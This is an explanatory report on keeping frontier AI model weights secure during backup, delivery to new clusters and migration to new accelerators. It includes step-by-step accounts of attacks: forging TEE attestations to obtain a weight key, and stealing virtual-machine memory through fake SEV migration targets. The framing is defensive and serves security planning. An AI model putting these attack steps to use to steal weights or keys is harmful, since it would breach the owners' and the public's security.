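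Even an honest backup puts the ciphertext outside the data centre, where a thief with a copy needs only the key. The limit would then have to stop the key from leaving, and no practical limit could, because 256 bits cross a 1 Mbit/s link in about a quarter of a millisecond. Steps 1 and 2 therefore use a separate backup key, *B*. If the data centre's everyday weight key also decrypted the outside copies, an attacker inside could send out 32 bytes and finish the theft elsewhere. Once the data centre has erased *B*, the attacker can find the plaintext weights, which are too large to send quickly, and an everyday key that does not open any outside copy. However, *B* is briefly present in the data centre during encryption, so the machine encrypting the weights has to be trustworthy at that moment.

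### The SL5 Standard's answer: encrypted drives

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts every system with direct access to the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated network inside a single facility. Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave the enclave. An owner may set up enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer above the outbound limit must travel on encrypted physical media.

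They list what the limit should be as an open question, but say that it should depend on the size of the model and the attackers the owner expects. They also assume that the weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave the enclave, and say that an owner would need different controls otherwise.

For a finished model, physical transport works well. Sending 1.05 TB on a drive to a site six hours away averages 389 Mbit/s, nearly 400 times the speed of a 1 Mbit/s link. The outbound limit does not slow the restore either, because the data is then entering an enclave. If the owner has already loaded the weights into an enclave elsewhere, losing one facility reduces computing capacity but does not destroy the model. However, the owner then has to defend two sites.

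A model still in training changes constantly, so the owner has to decide how often to send a drive. At the daily cost estimated earlier for 100,000 GPUs, an owner who sent a drive once a week could lose up to $33.6 million of work, plus any work saved on a drive still in transit. The drives would also have to carry the optimizer state, which can be several times larger than the weights. Daily shipments would reduce the possible loss but give attackers seven times as many chances to intercept a drive.

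Training one model across several facilities is much harder. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it may be infeasible under their rule, or may need methods very different from today's. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients (the corrections that training makes to the weights) once a day on physical media. If a training step took 10 seconds, each site would complete 8,640 steps between exchanges.

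They are also unsure whether the rule is necessary. The draft allows encrypted network links between facilities outside the enclaves, with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link. One of their main open questions is whether even several such devices in a row could protect a long-distance link against a state, and they say new evidence may change the requirements. If they decided such links were safe, network backups between enclaves might become possible, but only if they also relaxed the outbound limit.

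### Guarding the drives in transit

Thiergart and colleagues ask for "appropriate physical safeguards" for the media but do not specify them. The most important precaution is probably to send the key by a different route and only after the drive has arrived. The receiving site would check the ciphertext against the signed hashes and report back. The sending HSM would release the backup key to the receiving HSM only after that report.

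Using a new key for each shipment makes a lost drive much less serious. If a drive disappears, the owner can destroy its key and send another drive encrypted with a new key. The data on the missing drive then stays unreadable, provided that nobody had already copied the old key. If every shipment used the same key, destroying it would make the other backups unreadable too.

A thief who copies a drive and puts it back is harder to deal with, because nothing is missing. Numbered seals, two couriers and a signed record of each handover make copying more difficult, but none can prove that no copy was made. An owner facing a capable state should therefore plan as if that state has every ciphertext that has left the building. Sending Krawczyk's five fragments by separate routes would force the state to intercept at least three.

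Someone who intercepts a drive might also tamper with it. Hashes and authentication tags reveal changes to the weights but not to the drive's firmware, and malicious firmware could compromise the computer that reads the drive. The receiving site could read each drive on an isolated machine and pass on only the blocks that match the signed list. The draft standard already requires a physically separate staging area for data from outside, which might be usable for this.

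RAND's rules for SL5 are stricter and would rule out such shipments. Each device that carries information out of the isolated network may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, so a backup of the example model would need at least 100 discs of 10.5 GB. All 1,050 GB would count towards the 50 GB monthly limit. RAND makes an exception only for weights that leave inside an HSM-like device, similar to the secure weight module, and it left open whether one such device should be able to copy its weights to another. Until somebody builds such a device, an owner who follows RAND's rules cannot use the draft standard's backup method.

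### Copied now, decrypted later

An opponent with a copied ciphertext can store it until large quantum computers exist. These would be little help in breaking the encryption of the file itself, because the best known quantum search would still need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a 256-bit key, which is far too many to be feasible. Regenscheid (2026), in slides on NIST's plans, says that the institute will continue to approve symmetric methods (which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt) with at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

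The key is at risk if the owner moved or wrapped it using a public-key method that a large quantum computer could break, as many systems do. Regenscheid lists RSA and Diffie-Hellman, including its elliptic-curve versions, as vulnerable. Diffie-Hellman lets two devices agree on a shared key over an open line.

| How the owner protects the backup key | Could a quantum computer expose it later? |
|---|---|
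| Wraps it under a 256-bit symmetric key that stays in HSMs | No, as far as anyone knows |
| Wraps it under an HSM's RSA public key | Yes, if the thief also copied the wrapped key |
| Sends it between devices that agree on a key by Diffie-Hellman | Yes, if someone recorded the exchange |
| Splits it by Shamir's method and hands over the shares in person | No, unless the thief gets enough shares |
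| Sends the shares over links protected by RSA or Diffie-Hellman | Yes, if someone recorded enough of them |
| Uses a newer method designed to resist quantum attack | No, as far as anyone knows |

An owner might use the safe method in the first row for storage but still expose the key when sending it to a restored site. An opponent who had copied the ciphertext and recorded that exchange could eventually read the weights.

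*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out NIST's proposed timetable for retiring the vulnerable methods. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the document as a draft in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*, the dates depend on a method's strength. US federal systems should begin to move away from methods with 112 bits of security, such as RSA with 2,048-bit keys, from 2031. Stronger versions of the vulnerable methods remain acceptable until the end of 2035. Encryption Consulting, a vendor, reports that the White House budget office has told agencies, in memo M-26-15, to follow the draft and complete their migration by 2035. The company also notes that replacing HSMs often takes years, so owners may need to start well before the deadline.

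Owners of weights should not wait for these dates, because the deadlines govern which methods agencies may use from then on and do not protect a wrapped key that someone has already copied. The replacement methods are ready to use. In September 2025, NIST finished its recommendations on key encapsulation, the main replacement for RSA and Diffie-Hellman in key exchange. A cautious owner could combine an old and a new method so that an attacker would have to break both.

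Digital signatures are less urgent to replace, because breaking one does not reveal anything in old recordings. But Regenscheid also lists the common signature methods as vulnerable, and an attacker who broke one could forge an attestation or a firmware update. Before quantum computers can break these signatures, owners have to replace them on every device that can still obtain a weight key.

Weights also lose value as they age, which limits the harm from decrypting them late. According to another RAND report, on protecting the research insights behind AI models, better algorithms provide roughly a threefold gain in effective compute each year. If that continued, matching the training run estimated earlier at $290 million would cost about $11 million after three years, $1.2 million after five and $15,000 after nine. Cheaper chips would lower these figures further. A thief who couldn't read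 the file until 2035 would then gain a model that many others could afford to train.

However, nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a quantum computer could arrive sooner. Some of the harm would also not depend on the cost of training. A model may have memorised private data, and its weights could help an attacker find weaknesses in later models built from it. Wrapping the key safely adds almost nothing to the cost of a backup, so an owner has little reason to count on old weights becoming worthless.

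## How could a new cluster receive the weights?

An owner can send the encrypted weights to a new cluster the same way as a backup, over a network or on drives. Delivering the weight key is harder, because the new machines have never held it and may belong to another company. The usual proposal is attested key release, in which a key service sends the key only to hardware whose signed attestation meets the owner's policy.

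### From first boot to readable weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design in their paper on confidential inference. (Pattern Labs now calls itself Irregular.) For a server with several GPUs, the exchange would run as follows:

1. The server boots, and its processor measures each layer of software and starts a TEE. Each GPU boots into a confidential mode and signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
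2. A loader program inside the TEE creates a fresh key pair. The private half *s* never leaves the TEE's protected memory.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurements and the public half *p*. The loader sends it to the key service with the GPU reports and the wrapped weight key.
4. The key service checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and that the measurements match the owner's policy. It then unwraps the weight key *K* and returns Enc(*p*, *K*).
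5. The loader recovers *K* with *s*, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running whole clusters in this way, combines the evidence from a server's processor and GPUs into one report so the service can check them together.

The fresh key pair protects *K* from the server's ordinary software, which relays all these messages. That software could replace *p* with another public key, but the processor would not sign a statement pairing that key with the approved measurements. When the server restarts, *s* disappears and the loader has to request *K* again. This exchange, like the one that delivers a backup key, should use a quantum-resistant method.

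The loader contains no secrets, so the owner can let outsiders inspect its code. The same loader can also load many models, so a new model doesn't necessarily require a new policy. But a measurement only identifies the program that is running, and an approved program can still have a bug that leaks the weights. The owner therefore has to audit the source code and confirm that the finished program matches it, for example by having several parties build it separately and compare results. An attacker who broke into the build computers early enough could get malicious code onto the approved list. Later attestations would then correctly report that an approved program was running, but they wouldn't protect the weights.

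### Who runs the key service?

The most convenient choice is a key service run by the cluster's cloud provider. AWS, for example, offers isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, each enclave's attestation is a single document whose signature can be traced to AWS. The weights' owner can set a policy in AWS's key service that allows decryption only for an enclave with the right measurements.

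Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain how an attacker could get around this policy after taking over the owner's AWS administrator account. The attacker would find the encrypted weights in cloud storage and the key that protects them, edit the policy to give themselves decryption permission, and then decrypt the weights. They would not need to forge an attestation or break into a TEE, because whoever can change the policy decides what counts as approved hardware.

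An owner can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, away from the cloud provider. It then has to secure the connection between the two sites and write software that checks attestations correctly, which is difficult. The service could also run inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key never leaves it, as RAND's two highest security levels require. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so they would have to stay on and keep the key in encrypted memory. A new cluster would still need to get the key from the old one, whose TEE would have to check the new cluster's attestation.

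For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when machines need to decrypt the weights. This would suit the opening of a new cluster, because the owner knows the date and the machines in advance, but it would be less suitable for chip failures, which happen many times a day. Once the cluster is running, the owner could take the service offline and let working machines pass the weights to replacements, as Meta's training system already does. Each machine would then decide which others receive the weights, so it would have to check its neighbours' attestations as strictly as the key service did.

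### What current accelerators offer and lack

NVIDIA's H100 supports confidential computing but leaves some data unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU but not the GPU's own memory. NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, is also unprotected, so GPUs that need protection have to exchange data through the host server. According to the paper, the later B100 encrypts both GPU memory and NVLink traffic, but no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode at the time, so the overhead could not be measured.

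*C8s* contradicts this account of the H100 and says that confidential mode also encrypts the GPU's memory. An owner should confirm with the manufacturer which account is correct before releasing a key, because someone who probes the memory could read the weights more easily if the memory is not encrypted.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links from processor to GPU and between GPUs in NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B100. A remote verifier checks the processor's and GPU's attestations together, and the GPU releases its session keys only after that check succeeds.

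Thiergart and colleagues still find that Blackwell falls short of SL5. Its memory isolation and its checks on code depend on the processor's TEE. They want the accelerator to control both itself, so that the weights stay safe even if an attacker takes over the host. The weights would arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar option in which the key service releases the key directly to the accelerator and the processor only forwards data it cannot read.

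Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine several authorised operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware attests to the whole sequence of tasks. Another is to allow only larger, combined operations that have been verified not to leak data, either individually or together. The owner could do this without the chip maker's help, but it might make the software more complex.

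NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale TEE. In a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026), NVIDIA described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

For example, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need 1,389 such racks, with about 150,000 processors and GPUs to attest. If one chip in 1,000 had outdated firmware, and the key service rejected any rack containing such a chip, it would reject about 10% of the racks (1 − 0.999<sup>108</sup>). An owner in a hurry might then relax the policy to accept older firmware, including versions with known flaws.

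Some accelerators have no confidential mode. An owner can still let only the processor's TEE communicate with such a chip, but the weights then travel to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach is not airtight.

### Forged attestations

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed attacks that let someone with physical access to a server copy the key that signs its attestations and use it to forge them.

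*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a weakness in how current TEEs encrypt a server's main memory. The same data stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. An attacker can place an interposer, a small recording device, between a memory module and its slot and work out secrets from patterns in the traffic. On Intel's TEEs, the attestation key passes through main memory, so an attacker can extract it too.

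| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR5, used in newer servers |
| TEEs attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Under $1,000 | About $1,000 |
| Time | Under 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |

The costs and times come from the forum post. An account in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, gives three minutes for TEE.fail, which may differ from the forum post's figure because it covers a different part of the attack. According to the same account, the attacker also has to compromise the server's operating system kernel. This is easy for someone who owns the server, so an attacker can buy a genuine machine and extract its key at home without going near a guarded data centre.

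According to the forum post, the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software gave it the highest trust level. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that in some cases they extracted attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status". They could also run AI workloads with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's GPU attestation. They told SecurityWeek that this was possible because NVIDIA's scheme uses the processor's TEE as its trust anchor. Thiergart and colleagues criticise the same dependence in Blackwell.

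Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their TEEs protect against, and SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. A software update could not repair the memory encryption because it is built into the chip, so servers already in use will remain vulnerable for as long as they run. Sakurai notes that an older Intel design for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption at every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance. He does not expect robust hardware fixes in 2026.

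### Why one forged device is enough

The WireTap researchers used a single forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs. The network then sent them its consensus seed, a secret that its trusted machines share. They recommended that such networks stop admitting machines based on attestation alone.

A weight key is also a shared secret, so the same attack would work on a key service that accepted any genuine chip. The thief would send a forged statement containing their own public key, receive *K* encrypted to that key, and use *K* to decrypt a stolen copy of the encrypted weights on an ordinary computer. Every export path is safe only if nobody can admit a false device, and this attack breaks that condition. Limits on outbound data would not prevent this, because the key is small enough to pass under them.

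An attacker is more likely to steal at least one attestation key in a larger cluster. If each of 12,500 servers independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key to an attacker, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>12,500</sup> ≈ 71%. Real thefts would probably not be independent, since one dishonest technician could attack several servers, but the owner would still have to protect every server because a thief needs only one.

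An owner could reduce the damage from a forged attestation by encrypting each server's portion of the weights under a different key. If three servers shared a model, one forgery would then give a thief only a third of it. But the thief could pose as each server in turn, so the service would have to record which chip had received which portion and refuse any other request. A third is still more than the quarter that RAND considers potentially dangerous for some models.

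Restricting access to the ciphertext and the key service would also help. A thief with a forged attestation still needs a copy of the encrypted file, so the owner has reason to guard it even though it is unreadable without the key. If the key service accepts only requests that arrive over a private link from the new cluster, a thief working from elsewhere would first have to break into that site's network.

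### Proving who controls a machine

Ordinary attestation does not show who physically controls a machine. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's GPU attestation does not show where a machine is. A key service can request this information separately.

Sakurai's proposal, TEE Anchor, is a registry of approved chips. When an organisation installs a server, it reads the processor's unique identifier from data signed by the chip maker and issues a certificate for that identifier. The key service later checks the server's attestation as usual, then compares the identifier in the attestation with the one in the certificate. A thief who has extracted a key from another server fails this test because the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from.

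In Sakurai's prototype, registering a server took at most 7.1 milliseconds, so the computing for 12,500 servers would take about a minute and a half. The tests on Arm's TEE used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The organisation can remove a server from the registry without waiting for the chip maker, which matters when it sells or scraps old machines. Removal stops later key releases to that server but cannot take back a key it already has.

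Intel offers a similar system, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a statement about the machine's identifier. Sakurai reports that it now ships with Intel's standard attestation software, but it covers only Intel's TEEs. AMD gives registered cloud providers special attestation keys that identify the provider, but other organisations generally can't get them. A registry of processors alone would not identify the GPUs, so a careful owner would list both.

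Cloud providers differ in whether they certify that a machine is their own. According to the forum post, a confidential virtual machine on Google's cloud has no signature tying it to Google's premises, and the poster says he could run Google's published firmware in his basement and get an identical-looking attestation. Work on adding such a link was reportedly under way. Microsoft's Azure provides a signature showing that a machine runs in Azure, but the underlying hardware attestation measures Microsoft's software layer instead of the customer's. AWS signs everything itself, but Nitro has no memory encryption, so it would not protect against an AWS insider with physical access.

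All these checks depend on trusting the organisation that vouches for the machine. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach an approved server or tamper with hardware before delivery. Physical inspection addresses some of these cases. The draft SL5 Standard calls for counterfeit detection and physical inspection of components, and for two-person rules in the areas that hold protected systems.

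An inspector can find an interposer that is still in place, but not one that an attacker removed after copying the key. According to the forum post, a factory reset gives a machine with Intel processors a new identifier, so statements forged with the copied key under the old identifier no longer match a current endorsement. The owner should therefore inspect a server, reset it, register it and only then release the key to the weights. In any other order, the registry might include a chip whose key an attacker had already copied.

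| Check | Attacker uses their own server | Attacker copied the key before installation | Insider attacks a server after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attestation | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Registry of chip identifiers | Blocks the attack | No protection by itself | No protection |
| Inspection and reset before registration | No protection by itself | Blocks the attack if the reset replaces the identity | No protection |
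| Guards and repeated inspection | No protection | No protection | Makes the attack harder and easier to detect |

A design that never exposed the chip's secret to main memory would remove much of this problem. In *Tessera*, the owner encrypts the model key with one chip's public key, and the private key stays in fuses inside that chip, where a memory interposer cannot reach it. But *Tessera* is a design for small devices that has not been built, and its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip.

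### Facilities designed for sealed weights

An owner who builds the data centre can rely less on remote checks. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for running finished models at SL5. Each facility would divide its systems into strictly separated parts, connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. The software would be fixed, and few people would be allowed inside. RAND says such facilities can be built now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because their restrictions make them unsuitable for most other uses.

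A data diode pointing inward would suit the delivery of encrypted weights, because nobody could use that link to send them out again. But attested key release needs traffic in both directions, because the hardware must send a statement before the service can encrypt a key to it. The outbound link that carries the model's answers could also carry this few-kilobyte statement, but it would then have to accept another kind of message.

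Alternatively, the owner could place the key service inside the facility and have custodians bring in the key. The custodians could inspect the hardware on the same visit, so the owner would not have to rely on remote attestation alone. This would be slower, because each new model or backup site would need another visit.

Fixed software simplifies the attestation policy, since the service has to recognise only one approved version, but it also makes flaws in the loader slower to fix.

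### Clusters that belong to partners

Most owners of large models cannot run everything in their own data centers. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists 11 cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Nebius. Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD in October 2025 to supplement its NVIDIA chips. US policy also promotes exporting American AI systems to allied countries, which could put more clusters abroad.

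Jang concludes that model weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. The forum post makes the related point that sharing a secret with more operators makes it less safe, because any one of them can leak it. This differs from having more operators run the same calculation, which makes the result more trustworthy because one honest operator can expose a false result.

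NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for delivering encrypted models to customers' own premises. The customer's cluster receives the encrypted weights, and a key-release authority sends the key after attestation. According to NVIDIA, the developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and the customer's data stays private. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company running the hardware is trusted to keep the service available but not to see the weights, the keys or the decrypted memory.

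According to the same document, the design does not protect against physical attack, side channels (leaks through effects such as timing or power use), flaws in the software that runs the model, or a compromised key-release administrator. Physical attack is an important gap because the company that is not supposed to see the weights has the hardware in its building. A dishonest partner could take its time attaching an interposer to a registered server. Confidential computing would still stop a curious administrator who stayed within normal software access, and it would make deliberate theft harder to pass off as an accident.

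If a partner is willing to tamper with hardware, the owner has to rely on measures outside the chip, such as contractual rights to inspect, its own guards at the site and locked racks that record every opening. According to the forum post, a physical attack at a major cloud provider would probably be noticed, because several people would have to smuggle in equipment, install it on a running server and retrieve the data. A partner with only a handful of staff offers less of this protection.

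Governments can also force a partner or a chip maker to help. The forum post suggests Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of every processor they sell, and Sakurai says a TEE's vendor knows the attestation key or the secret behind it. A government that obtained such a secret and controlled the cloud provider's network could impersonate an approved machine without physical access to one.

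The forum post calls this scenario speculative. Its example, the US national security letter, is a demand for records and might not cover signing keys, although other legal powers could. A registry of chip identifiers would not prevent this, because the government could forge a statement for a chip already on the list. An owner worried about a particular state would have to keep the weights out of that state's reach and choose chips whose makers keep no copy of the attestation secrets, if it can find such chips.

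## How could sealed weights move to a new generation of accelerators?

Moving sealed weights to new accelerators usually means converting them as well as copying them. When one HSM clones a key to another, the key's 32 bytes stay the same, whatever the key is for. But new accelerators may run fastest with a different number format, have more memory per chip and need newly compiled programs. Some machine therefore has to decrypt the old file, convert the weights and encrypt the result, and anyone who controls that machine during the job can read the whole model.

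If the new chips still support the old format, the owner can put off converting the weights. It can release the weight key to the new chips as it would to any new cluster, and the machines can divide up the weights as they load them. But the owner then gives up much of the speed it paid for. For example, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* gives the computing power of the TPU 8tx, a new system built on Google's own AI chips, at 4-bit precision.

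### From 8 bits to 4

Take the model from the backup example, which has 1.05 trillion parameters at 8 bits each and fills 1.05 terabytes (TB). A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so 4-bit formats usually store a shared scale for each small block of weights. A simple version would convert a block containing 0.42, −0.16, 0.07 and −0.70 as follows:

1. The converter finds the largest weight, ignoring signs, which is 0.70. It divides this by 7, the largest whole number the format uses, to get a scale of 0.10.
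2. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result, which gives 4, −2, 1 and −7.
3. It stores these numbers in 4 bits each, together with the scale.
4. The new chip multiplies them by the scale and gets 0.40, −0.20, 0.10 and −0.70.

The scale depends on the values in the block, so the converter can't work on ciphertext. The rounding is also irreversible. It increased the third weight by 43%, and the original value can't be recovered from the new file. An owner who may later want another format has to keep the 8-bit version.

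If 16 weights share each 8-bit scale, a weight takes 4.5 bits on average and the whole model shrinks to 0.59 TB. The 8-bit weights need at least 11 chips with 96 gigabytes (GB) of memory each, whereas the 4-bit weights would fit on three chips with 216 GB each, the figure TechRadar gives for the TPU 8tx. If each old chip holds an eleventh of the model and each new chip a third, the first new chip would hold the contents of three old chips and two thirds of a fourth. An owner who had encrypted each portion under a different key, to limit the damage from a forged attestation, would have to bring those keys together for the conversion.

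| Task | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Read | The encrypted weights and their signed hashes, the weight key, a description of the model's structure, and often sample inputs that show how large the intermediate values become |
| Write | The 4-bit weights and scales, divided for the new chips and encrypted under a new key; new hashes; and a signed record of which file and which version of the converter produced them |
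| Check | That the input matches its hashes, that no part is missing or contains impossible values, that the new model behaves like the old one, and that any machine asking for the new key is approved |

Rewriting the weights is quick. At one gigabyte per second, reading them takes 18 minutes and writing the rounded version takes 10. The converter can round one layer at a time, so an ordinary server has enough memory.

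Converted weights are harder to check than a cloned key, where any difference is an error and would reveal tampering. Conversion changes nearly every number, so a compromised converter could hide deliberate changes among the rounding errors. The owner could have two independently built machines do the conversion and compare the hashes of their output, if the program always gives the same result for the same input. The owner would also need to run both versions of the model on the same questions and repeat its safety tests, because rounding could weaken the model's refusals as well as its abilities. These tests need accelerators and would probably take much longer than the conversion.

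The new chips also need new programs, because a compiler turns the description of the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. The new programs will change the attestation measurements, so the owner has to audit the new software and add it to the key service's policy before any new machine can receive a key.

### Three places to convert

The owner could convert the weights in the old hardware, in the new hardware or in a separate sealed machine.

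| Place | What the new cluster receives | Main weakness | Does it work with secure weight modules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hardware | 4-bit weights and a new key | A cluster that serves the model has to run a program that writes out weights | No, because the old module cannot release its weights |
| New hardware | 8-bit weights and their key | Untried hardware receives the most valuable copy | Only if the module can convert weights while loading them |
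| Separate converter | 4-bit weights and a new key | Plaintext exists in one more place, which the owner has to maintain and guard | Yes, if the owner keeps a master copy |

The old hardware already holds the plaintext, so converting there doesn't expose the 8-bit weights to another device. But it conflicts with one of the strongest rules for protecting weights in use. According to Jang, RAND's requirements for Security Level 4 allow a TEE to run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's response, not weights, keys or intermediate values. A converter has to output weights, but it encrypts them, and RAND may not have meant to forbid that. Converting on the old hardware is also a bad idea if the owner is replacing it because of a security flaw.

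Converting the weights on the new hardware lets the owner test the result on the chips that will run it. The new machines would request the old weight key through attested key release, decrypt the 8-bit file and convert it. However, if their attestation turned out to have a flaw, a thief could have obtained the full-precision weights.

A separate converter needs only a few machines, so the owner can inspect them much more thoroughly than a cluster of 12,500 servers. The converter could stay off every network and run only when custodians bring it a key. Neither cluster would then need a program that writes out weights. This seems the safest arrangement for an owner that changes hardware every year or two, though the converter's own hardware will also need replacing eventually.

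It is also the only one of the three that works with the secure weight module as designed. An old module only runs inference, so it cannot output its weights for conversion. Even if modules could copy weights to one another, the new one would receive them in the old format. The new module could convert the weights as it loaded them, but this would add another function to a device whose security depends on its simplicity.

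The owner of such modules therefore needs a master copy of the weights elsewhere, in the highest precision available, with the master key in HSMs. A thief would probably target that copy or the converter rather than the modules. The owner can keep the master key offline between conversions, so there would be few opportunities to steal it.

### How TPMs let keys move

Computer makers have dealt with a smaller version of this problem. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that holds keys for one computer, and a motherboard failure can make the chip unusable. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the TPM standard.

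Version 1.2 of the TPM standard divided keys into migratable ones, which the owner could move, and non-migratable ones. An optional maintenance feature could transfer both kinds to a replacement TPM. The original TPM masked its root storage key, which protects the other keys, with random data and encrypted the result for the manufacturer. The manufacturer could remove the encryption but not the mask, so it needed the owner's cooperation to load the key into the replacement. The replacement had to be the same model from the same manufacturer. A scheme with this restriction would help recover weights after a chip failure but would prevent a move to a new generation of accelerators.

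TPM 2.0 instead controls copying through attributes that the owner chooses when creating a key:

- *fixedTPM* means that the key can never leave the chip.
- *fixedParent* means that the key cannot move on its own, although it can travel with the key that encrypts it, called its parent, if the parent can move.
- *encryptedDuplication* means that any copy must leave the chip encrypted for a new parent key.

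If neither *fixedTPM* nor *fixedParent* is set, a policy controls who can copy the key and can restrict the copy to one named destination. If *encryptedDuplication* is also off, someone who satisfies the policy can export the key in plaintext. An owner can't change these attributes after the key is created, so a weight key created with *fixedTPM* would be lost with the chip.

The old chip's identity does not move to the new chip. Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, note that each TPM has a unique endorsement key whose private half must never leave the TPM. Anyone who trusted the old chip has to decide separately whether to trust the new one.

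### Moving a running enclave

Researchers have also worked on moving enclaves, programs that run inside a TEE. An enclave normally saves its data under a key tied to one processor and one version of the program. Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026), in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments*, designed a system called Keyfort to move this data between small devices, such as the computers in cars:

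1. The operator tells both devices which enclave to move. The new device starts an inactive copy of the same program.
2. Both devices derive a one-time key *k* = H(*s*, *m*<sub>old</sub>, *m*<sub>new</sub>), where H is a hash function, *s* is a secret they share and the other two values are measurements of the programs.
3. The old enclave encrypts its data under *k* and stops accepting input.
4. The new enclave decrypts the data and confirms that it has succeeded.
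5. The old device destroys its enclave, and the new one starts work.

If something goes wrong before step 5, the old enclave resumes. A message lost during step 5 can leave neither enclave running, in which case the operator receives an alarm. Wilde and colleagues accept this because the alternative is a small risk that both run at once. If the weights have no backup, though, it would be reckless to destroy the old copy before confirming that the new one works.

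TALOS, a design from *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (Vasileaidis, Schunter and colleagues, 2025), requires stronger evidence before the old machine shuts down the original program. As the program restarts, the new machine records its layout in memory and its requests to the operating system, then sends a hash of this record to the old machine. The old machine shuts down the original only if the hash matches the one it expects. The researchers built versions for Intel's SGX and for Keystone, an open-source TEE, so the approach isn't limited to one vendor's processors.

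Both designs are fast for small programs. In tests on two small boards with a 311 Mbit/s connection, Keyfort moved up to 16 kilobytes in 1.3 to 1.5 seconds, with less than 0.7 seconds of interruption. One megabyte, the largest size tested, took 4.5 seconds, including 3.7 seconds of interruption. Vasileaidis and colleagues report that a complete TALOS migration takes about 550 milliseconds on an Intel server, but their average times for its three phases add up to 807 milliseconds. Neither figure includes network delays.

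The example model is about a million times larger than the largest payload in Keyfort's tests. Keyfort takes roughly three more seconds for each extra megabyte, so 1.05 TB would take about 36 days at that rate. Data centre servers are far faster than the boards used in these tests. An owner could also avoid the problem by using Keyfort to move only the 32-byte weight key, which is within the size range that Wilde and colleagues tested, and sending the encrypted weights separately.

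Keyfort requires the same program on both devices when it moves an enclave, and it can update a program only on the same device. A new accelerator requires a new device and a new program at once, and the old device can't run code compiled for the new one. Both designs also normally allow only one active copy of a program, whereas a model in service runs on thousands of machines. They are better suited to moving the key service than the model.

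### How migration features have failed

Cloud companies already migrate whole virtual machines between servers, which lets them repair a server without interrupting a customer. Google Cloud made live migration generally available in April 2026 for some virtual machines protected by AMD's TEE, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), according to its *Release notes*. Any secret in a virtual machine's memory, including a weight key, moves with it.

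In 2019, Buhren and colleagues extracted the private keys that identify three AMD EPYC processors. They described how such a key would let a dishonest administrator steal a virtual machine's memory:

1. The attacker extracts the key from any SEV processor, which could be one they own.
2. They use it to sign a public key of their own, so that they appear to be a genuine AMD machine.
3. They tell the victim's server to migrate the virtual machine to this supposed destination.
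4. The server's security processor checks the signatures, encrypts the memory and wraps the encryption keys for the attacker.
5. The attacker unwraps the keys and decrypts the memory.

The attack works even if the victim's server has no flaw. It requires access to the server's management interface and a customer policy that permits migration. Buhren and colleagues considered such a policy likely because migration helps keep services available. In terms of the test for export paths, the attacker has added a false device to the approved set.

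AMD's fixes for the firmware flaws did not prevent key extraction, because the processors still accepted older firmware with a valid signature. An attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version and extract the key. The key also never changed, so a key taken before an update remained valid after it. Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the key from both the chip's permanent secret and its firmware versions. A key stolen through old firmware would then identify the machine as running old firmware, and other machines could refuse to send it anything.

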